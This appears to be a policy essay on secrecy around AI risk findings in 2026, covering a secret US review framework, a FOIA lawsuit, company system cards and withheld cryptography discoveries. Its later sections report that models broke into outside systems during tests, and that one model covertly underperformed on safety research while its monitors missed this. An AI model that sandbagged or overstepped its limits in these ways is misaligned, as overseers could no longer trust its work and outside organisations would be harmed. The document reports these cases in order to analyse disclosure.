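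The case for secrecy is strongest for the test material. If the laboratory published the flaws, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would no longer work. Attackers might also learn from the flaws.

Nobody could learn how to attack a computer from a score of 14 alone, though criminals might use it to choose a model. Hiding the rule has some justification, since a developer who knew the limit could adjust a model until it scored below it. But without the rule, readers can't tell whether 14 is alarming or whether the laboratory raised the limit after seeing the score.

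Revealing that a test took place is usually less dangerous than revealing anything else about it, although it can disclose that a company has an unannounced model. Hiding the test's existence does the most to prevent scrutiny, because nobody asks for the results of a test they don't know about.

### What the government published before June 2026

Publishing AI risk findings was optional even before 2026. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, helped run a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams spent two days testing a language model and other AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, as well as shortcomings in NIST's own guidance on AI risks. NIST never published the report on the exercise. Anonymous sources told Wired that the agency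 had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

Unnamed sources told Wired that officials withheld that study in the last months of the Biden administration because they guessed what their next superiors would want. If the sources are right, nobody had to classify the study or order its suppression.

NIST also houses the government's main AI testing unit. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading companies, according to the Congressional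 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The unit published some results anyway. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026.

### The June order and the pause on reports

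On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

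The order therefore made the government's cyber tests secret by default. It also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners." Nondisclosure terms would protect the companies' information. The order did not say that the framework would be secret, and it ruled out using the section on the framework to create a mandatory license.

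A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the sources' account.

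A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not confirm or explain the instruction. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause could therefore reflect fear of misuse, a contest between offices, or both, and no public document shows which.

Fear of misuse is a reasonable ground for withholding some results on unreleased American models, but a much weaker one for DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can download and test. A published evaluation might direct criminals to the most capable free model, but businesses can also learn from it about security faults in software they may be about to install. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina made a similar point in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office,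 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA, praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek, and asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible."

### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

On August 3 the White House announced it had completed the framework by its deadline but would not reveal the contents. An official said the administration would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

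The next day officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies. They did not plan to publish it, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies with access. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

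People briefed at the meetings described some of the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which the public cannot download, and only those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

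Little in that description looks dangerous to publish, and the order had already made the 30-day review public. The case for keeping the exact threshold secret is stronger, because publishing it could reveal how the NSA measures cyberattack skills. But the threshold is separate under the order, so officials could have published the framework without it. The leaks may, however, have missed a sensitive passage.

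Some companies worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime," Semafor reported. The Next Web argued that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

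Whether the reviews are really voluntary is disputed and hard to settle without the text. Under the order, the framework section cannot be read as authority for a mandatory license. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies aware of this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

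Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Three large developers saw a draft before their smaller rivals had seen anything, which gave them an advantage whatever the officials intended, but this does not show that officials kept the framework secret for that purpose. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling," and Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) could not establish the reason.

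### The lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. A sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) describes the agencies' responses, which were mostly procedural. The White House science office replied on August 17 that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so the group had to paste the text into an e-mail. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not acknowledge the request. Cairncross's office did not answer an appeal.

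Protect Democracy sued all four on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) described the framework as rules by which the government "now governs" AI. The group's proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require a complete search by September 15 and the release of all nonexempt records by September 30, with an index justifying each refusal.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues for disclosure on the grounds that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get early access, without a law from Congress. It adds that the administration has rewarded and punished companies before, and that it retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. According to Gizmodo, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused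 to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose." That history makes suspicion reasonable, but the White House also asked Anthropic to comment on the draft framework, so secrecy does not seem to have been a way of excluding that company. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the more serious claim that the framework could hide corruption, though no public record shows that it does.

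### The 132 pages and the 60 pages

In mid-September, the White House science office released 132 pages in this lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost everything in them was blacked out except a few names, including Kratsios's. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four defendants that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them.

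The figures do not conflict. The 132 pages came from one office, with redactions, under the original broad request. On September 15 the group narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a new cybersecurity clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The defendants found the 60 pages under that narrower request. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two sets overlap, so adding the figures could count some pages twice.

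FOIA lawsuits usually produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the October letter and its index, which Protect Democracy posted online:

| Record | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
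| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Despite the refusal, the index shows that the framework is seven pages long and that officials began clearing partners for early access by June 25. That was more than five weeks before the framework was finished, so the first approvals cannot have been based on its final text. The government also explained that the partner names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, which suggests that many of the partners are the AI companies' own customers.

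No record in the index lists the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The only record offered on legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the order. Either the agencies have no separate legal memo on the two programs or the search did not find one.

### How well the exemptions fit

The government relied on four of FOIA's exemptions. They differ in how well they fit the records.

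Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The letter claimed that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage." That phrase matches none of the three classification levels, though it is closest to Top Secret, which requires "exceptionally grave damage."

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a record after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official directly involved. If that happened here, the government should be able to show the court who made the decision and when.

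The partner messages raise a further problem because only people with clearances may receive classified information, and the index describes most of these records as e-mails to AI companies. The companies may have cleared staff and secure systems, or officials may have classified the list as a whole after sending its parts, but a judge could ask the government to explain.

**Exemption 3** applies when another law requires or permits secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. Customer lists that a company submitted for security purposes might qualify, although they are not obviously threat information. The act seems less likely to cover a framework that the government wrote itself. Courts do not always agree on which laws qualify, according to a Department of Justice list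 of such laws.

The strongest ground for withholding the partner messages is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A list of an AI company's most important customers would interest its competitors, and perhaps foreign hackers. But the exemption does not obviously justify withholding every word of 28 messages, which presumably also contain dates, greetings and standard terms.

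**Exemption 5** protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well but the framework less well, because courts generally do not let agencies use the deliberative process privilege to withhold a final policy they are applying. The White House called the framework complete and had gone over its contents with outside companies. The presidential communications privilege might still apply, depending on who wrote the framework and for whom.

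FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. According to the letter, none of the 60 pages contained such a part. That is doubtful for the framework, which probably repeats some terms already published in the June order.

The refusal came despite an agreement the parties had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In the documents it reviewed for a summary published on November 6, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. The weak points above are therefore questions for a judge, who could read the seven pages in private.

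### The testing center since the summer

In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The director hired in April had lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

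Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, and the article mentions no public explanation of why the reports ended.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and money, which it needs. Its $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of what the British center receives. Both could happen, and neither side has shown that anyone has altered a result. An informal reporting line makes alteration harder to detect, because it may leave no written instructions for auditors to find.

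The center still publishes some of its work, so the statement that it has "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Comments are due by February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.) NIST also lists new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

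The center therefore still explains how to run tests but no longer publishes how particular models performed. Companies and outside researchers can use its guidance to test models they have access to, but the guidance does not help anyone judge a model that only the government and its developer have examined.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the center's counterpart, could offer a way around this if it tested the same models and published its findings. It had early access to American models in 2024 through the joint tests. It is unknown whether the institute has a place in the American framework. In August Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and British officials did not respond to its questions. The October index lists the messages that name partners, with the names withheld.

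### What companies leave out

When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its safety tests and the results. No classification rule applies to these cards. Companies leave information out of them in at least three ways, some easier for readers to detect than others.

A company may publish its risk findings late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. None of these models had a card at release, but journalists could see that and ask about it.

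A company may also publish a score without the material behind it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. The card rightly omits the plans, since a good plan is itself dangerous, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the graders scored them sensibly.

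In October 2025, Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of a report on sabotage risks. The redactions were marked, so readers could at least tell that something was missing. They can't tell when a company doesn't mention a test at all. If a company runs ten tests for dangerous abilities and reports only the eight with reassuring results, its model card looks the same as that of a company that ran only those eight. Outsiders can't calculate how often this happens, for the same reason that nobody can calculate how often officials misuse classification.

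Companies have good and bad reasons for withholding findings. Details can help attackers, reveal how a company trains its models or spoil a test for future use. They can also alarm customers, attract lawsuits or delay a release. Companies seldom explain individual omissions, so a short model card could reflect any of these motives. Several laws now govern what developers must publish and what they may redact. The companies have also restricted access to weaknesses that their models found in widely used cryptography, and they are in contact with the NSA about them.

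### What companies disclosed against their own interest

Companies have also published findings that made them look bad. Such findings are stronger evidence of candor than favorable test results, because a company gains little from inventing a failure.

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during safety tests. OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three such cases. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to report one, as Nolan noted.

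Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covered four incidents. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Although Anthropic could have blamed only the configuration error, it judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. The assessment did not cover another incident that British government testers had reported, so at least one finding about an American model reached the public through a foreign agency.

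These disclosures are limited evidence of openness, because the affected organizations could have discovered and announced the intrusions themselves, and the developers may have wanted to speak first.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, is harder to explain that way. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when framed as research on improving AI abilities. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior, and the company did not find the exact cause.

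Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding this. They could have compared scores on the two kinds of task, but they would first have needed a reason to look. OpenAI had one because its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions. The company also published the failure of its monitors, which an organization protecting its reputation would leave out. One report cannot show how many similar findings OpenAI has withheld, but this one shows that a company can describe a serious failure in public, with numbers, without giving anyone the means to cause harm.

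### Does this amount to secrecy creep?

The American government's conduct in 2026 clearly meets part of the definition of secrecy creep, the gradual spread of secrecy beyond what its original reason required:

| Date | What became or stayed secret | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Cyber tests and the threshold for covered models | The order classified the process without giving a specific reason |
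| June 9 (reported) | CAISI's reports on AI models | A pause while agencies carried out the order, amid fear of misuse |
| August 4 (reported) | The framework, although the order had not made it secret | None given publicly |
| October 30 | The framework, the partner names and the draft order | National security, company confidences, shared cyber information and privileged advice |

Secrecy spread from a classified test of cyber skills to general reports on AI models, and then to the rules and the names of participants. The pause in reports also lasted longer than the reported reason seemed to require. It was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, and the framework was complete by August. Three months later the reports had not resumed, though officials could reply that other parts of the order were unfinished.

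The evidence is weaker on whether secrecy spread to more people. The order provides for nondisclosure terms during reviews, but outsiders don't know how many company employees and partners must keep the government's secrets as a result.

The last part of the definition is the hardest to establish because it depends on how much secrecy the original reason required. Fear that criminals will misuse a model can justify hiding test material and perhaps the threshold, but it does not obviously justify hiding seven pages of procedure or an evaluation of a Chinese model that anyone can download. On the public evidence, secrecy creep is the best description of the pause on reports and probably describes the framework too. It fits the partner names least well, since customer lists are ordinary business secrets.

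Calling it creep does not establish why officials acted. They could have taken the same steps because they sincerely feared cyberattacks, wanted to protect their office's territory or favored certain companies. NIST withheld the 2024 red-teaming study more than a year before the June order, so findings could also be withheld without any of these steps.

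## How far does the record of state secrecy apply to AI risk findings?

The American record suggests a warning about artificial intelligence (AI) that consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold a risk finding usually gain more from silence than from publishing it.
2. Outsiders cannot check a finding they cannot see.
3. Where American officials had that incentive and outsiders could not check them, secrecy outgrew its original reasons and hid errors.
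4. Secrecy about AI risks will therefore do the same unless something constrains it.

The evidence that governments overclassify and that secrecy tends to grow is strong, although secrecy shrank in the 1990s under a presidential deadline for declassification, and nobody knows how often officials used it to hide misconduct. Applying this record to AI is more doubtful. It applies directly to federal AI testers, who are officials under the same classification rules, but it applies to companies only if their incentives are similar and their findings are as hard to check.

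### What a company gains from silence

A company, like an official, can lose more by disclosing a danger than by withholding it. If it reports that its model helps people make weapons, it may lose customers or have to delay a launch, while most of the benefit of disclosure goes to the public. The company also chooses the tests and writes the system card, so it judges itself, as agencies do.

However, other people can sometimes discover what a company is hiding, which makes silence riskier. Suppose a company learns before a launch that its model occasionally gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. Publishing the finding has a 20 percent chance of delaying the launch by a month, which would cost $200 million, so the expected cost is $40 million. If the company stays silent and someone else finds the flaw, it loses $500 million in lawsuits and canceled contracts. Silence is cheaper only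 while the chance of exposure is below 8 percent (40 / 500). That chance is close to zero for an official guarding the only copy of a file, but it could be much higher than 8 percent for a company about to sell its model to millions of people.

The figures are invented, but they show why a company's secrecy may be less stable than an agency's. They also show that the motive for silence grows with the money at stake. If the delay cost $1 billion, silence would save money on average unless the chance of exposure exceeded 40 percent.

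Companies can also profit from announcing danger. In September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. The disclosure was useful to governments, but investors also learned from it that the model was very capable.

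Embarrassment therefore probably affects companies more selectively than the first premise suggests. A company has less reason to hide a finding that its model is powerful than a finding that its safeguards failed. But companies don't always hide such failures. OpenAI reported in November that its monitors had mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research.

### What outsiders can discover for themselves

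AI findings are often easier to reproduce than the B-29 accident report, which nobody outside the Air Force could have recreated. Once a company releases a model, rivals and independent testers can look for the same dangers, and the company's right to keep its own results private does not stop them from publishing theirs. However, outside researchers still have uncertain legal protection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares AI with computer security and warns that unclear and inconsistent policies leave people who report AI flaws at risk.

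Facts are easiest to rediscover when they do not depend on one company's model, as with a flaw in a mathematical method or a widely used program. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not disclose whether the two teams found the same weaknesses.

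Outsiders find it almost as hard to check a finding about an unreleased model as they did to check the accident report, because only the developer and perhaps the government have access to the model. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet. He named no models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sensible or even confirm that they happened.

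Even a published finding can be hard to check. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone can run the HAWK code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The post describes the AES result as a subtler speedup that is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to confirm that the theorem stated the right thing.

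The second premise is therefore weaker for released models than for state secrets, and about as strong for unreleased ones.

### Months instead of decades

AI findings go out of date much faster than the records covered by the 25-year rule. Suppose a company sells a model for eight months and discloses a serious flaw nine months after launch. That delay is far shorter than 25 years, but the model's users learn of the flaw too late. Public records requests are too slow to keep up, since the government took 84 days just to refuse Protect Democracy's request for its AI review framework.

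The speed also weakens the reasons for secrecy. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may not work on the next, so the developer can soon describe it safely. But a finding is sometimes still dangerous after the flaw is fixed. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Even if a company published a way to break today's encryption only after everyone had replaced it, adversaries could still use the method to read messages they had intercepted years before.

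The people affected by AI risk findings are also more widely spread. American classification rules consider only damage to the United States, and Congress and American courts supervise how officials apply them. A hospital in Nairobi may depend on the same encryption or AI model as one in Boston, but its managers have no representative in Congress. If the government or a company weighs only American interests, it will undervalue disclosure to people elsewhere, and it could also undervalue the harm a dangerous release would do to them.

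The warning still applies despite these differences, but the likely harm is different. A released model's dangers are less likely to stay hidden for long than the contents of government files were, because others can discover them. Brief concealment is more likely to matter, because a finding may be useful for only a few months.

### The best case for withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main theoretical case in *Information Hazards* (2011). He distinguished many kinds of information hazard, three of which bear directly on AI findings:

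- A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Learning that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb was useful to a weapons program before anyone had a design.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. A library may hold a thousand papers on toxins, and a warning about one of them saves a poisoner the search.

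Bostrom, who did not conclude that secrecy is usually right, suggested that the strongest reason for near-unlimited freedom of inquiry may itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could erode the habit of telling the truth. The history of classification gives this worry some support, since officials with the power to withhold dangerous facts also used it to withhold embarrassing ones.

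Publication can also ruin a test. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 200 questions, and a model can answer 30 percent of such questions. Its developer publishes 100 of them, and they end up in the model's training data. The model then gets all 100 right, plus 30 of the others, and scores 65 percent, although it is no better at the dangerous task. A developer who wanted a low score could instead train the model to refuse the published questions, and it would score 15 percent with the same ability. In both cases the testers have to write new questions, which requires experts, who are scarce.

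The most practical argument comes from computer security, whose specialists have handled dangerous findings for decades. Hall and colleagues trace the field's general preference for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learned how it worked. They accept that hiding a system's design makes it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because it creates a false sense of safety and keeps away people who might find mistakes. Most security researchers support graded disclosure, in which the finder first warns the people who can fix a flaw and publishes later.

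Delaying publication can be worthwhile even if others may find the flaw themselves. If a vulnerable encryption method takes 12 months to replace and the finder publishes the attack at once, criminals can use it for all 12 months. If the finder keeps it secret and criminals have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering it, they will have it for about three of the 12 months on average. At a 30 percent monthly chance, the average rises to about nine months, so secrecy helps much less.

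The comparison assumes that defenders start replacing the method right away, but they will do that only if somebody tells them. It also fits AI models imperfectly, because a software company can repair a program but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, a rule of withholding findings until a repair exists would justify withholding them forever.

### Conclusion, evidence and hazardous detail

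Most of these arguments justify withholding only part of a finding, which can be divided into a conclusion, evidence and hazardous detail. The conclusion is what the holder learned, for instance that a model makes it much easier to plan a biological attack. The evidence is what would let others check that conclusion, such as the number of participants, the scores and the grading rules. The hazardous detail is what would help someone do harm, such as the plans the participants wrote.

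Data hazards justify withholding a finding's details. Protecting a test justifies withholding its questions and answers, but rarely the overall score. Only idea and attention hazards can justify withholding the conclusion, and they are weak when the conclusion is already well known. By 2026, a criminal would have learned little from hearing that advanced AI models might help with cyberattacks, although the name of the best free model for the job would still have saved time.

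The three parts can overlap. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the withheld attack plans were both the hazard and the best evidence for the published scores. When the parts cannot be separated, outsiders need either a trusted person to inspect the withheld material or a reason to believe whoever holds it.

Government officials have often failed to separate the parts of a document that need secrecy from the parts that could be released. The CIA withheld whole State Department papers, and the White House refused to release any part of its AI framework.

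### The cryptography dispute

The discoveries Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 are the hardest case for the argument against withholding AI risk findings, because there are strong reasons to keep them secret and they affect almost everyone who uses the internet.

According to VandeHei, the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and the government's AI testing center that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal it.

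Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's research almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that everyone had complied. In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned new safeguards and limits on access to the findings, but not a pause.

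| Part of the finding | In this case | What the public had by December 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Some encryption now in use is weaker than experts believed | Yes, but not which methods or how much weaker |
| Evidence | The mathematics, and any results that would confirm it | No |
| Hazardous detail | How to carry out an attack | No |

The conclusion was useful on its own. The NSA's notice urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

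But publishing a conclusion can expose some of the detail. Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from its wording that a common group of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because the agency's older guidance already preferred the alternatives. He added that people should switch without waiting to settle the question.

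The warning may have told attackers where to look, which is an attention hazard. Suppose it doubled their monthly chance of finding the attack in the earlier example from 5 to 10 percent. They would then have it for about five of the 12 months instead of three. That harm is small if the alternative is that defenders never start to replace the method.

Vagueness also caused problems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, urged people not to ignore the warning and acknowledged that his company had received a briefing he could not fully describe. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then fell back on advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear." Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

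The evidence is the hardest part to release. A company with a complete attack could prove its claim without revealing the method, because an outsider could create a new key and challenge the company to sign a message with it. But the companies reported weaknesses rather than a working break, so the mathematics may be the only proof. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, but they did not publicly explain how they had checked it. Most outsiders have to rely on assurances, which officials have often given too readily.

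The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. A date might help a rival estimate how quickly American models were improving, but it would not help anyone break encryption. Outsiders could use it to calculate how long the government and the companies took to warn the public. The reason for hiding the dates is much weaker than the reason for hiding the mathematics, so the dates are a better test of good faith.

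There is little sign that embarrassment caused the secrecy. The flaws are in old mathematics that the companies did not invent, and finding them makes their models look impressive. Anthropic had also published its HAWK and AES results, which affected no system in use. The NSA has a more awkward conflict of interest because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness that only it knows about is valuable to it. However, VandeHei reported that the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

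#### Withholding a result or stopping the research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while defenders respond. But she thinks cryptography became strong because researchers attacked it openly for decades, and that no country or handful of laboratories can contain a mathematical discovery. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

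Her argument allows for secrecy about the hazardous detail, but it counts against the NSA's reported request, which would prevent anyone at the paused companies from obtaining a finding at all. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. One of the Reuters sources warned that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results, which would resemble the "born classified" rule for nuclear data. It is unclear whether the government would make the rules binding.

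The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that does not exist yet. This argument holds if theft from an American company is more likely than independent discovery abroad. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research themselves and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those figures are right, the pause had already used up about two thirds of the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue."

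Outsiders cannot compare the two risks properly, because the companies' security and the progress of foreign laboratories are secret. Unlike withholding a method, however, a pause stops defenders from learning which systems to replace. Goldwasser's distinction therefore seems right for research that companies can keep secure. It is less useful if their security is as weak as some intelligence officials fear.

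### Do secret rules favor large firms?

In September 2026 more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories while everyone else worked without knowing the rules. Officials had previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

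Few small developers would face a review now, because the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, so their immediate disadvantage may be small. But a growing company cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen, while its larger rivals can time their launches and build the required security in advance. Investors may also hesitate to back a company that could become subject to an unknown rule.

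Security clearances for cryptography research could have a similar effect, because large companies can afford secure facilities and lawyers more easily than university groups or start-ups can. But clearances would also hurt large companies, which employ many foreign experts. The three companies that paused their work are among the biggest in the industry.

The cryptography warning shows why officials might still prefer to brief a few large firms. Tsai records that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare joined the AI developers in urging a rapid switch. If these companies upgrade their systems early, millions of smaller customers benefit without knowing the secret. That reasoning applies to a dangerous flaw that a few firms can fix for everyone, but not to the rules of a government review, which each developer has to follow for itself.

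## Which safeguards could govern withheld AI risk findings?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, made it the first American state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information in a standard form. Developers may withhold some details if they explain why. The law includes several of the checks that reduced government secrecy, but it sets no date by which a withheld finding must become public.

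### What California requires

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers." These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By the day it releases a new model, such a company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangers the law lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon.

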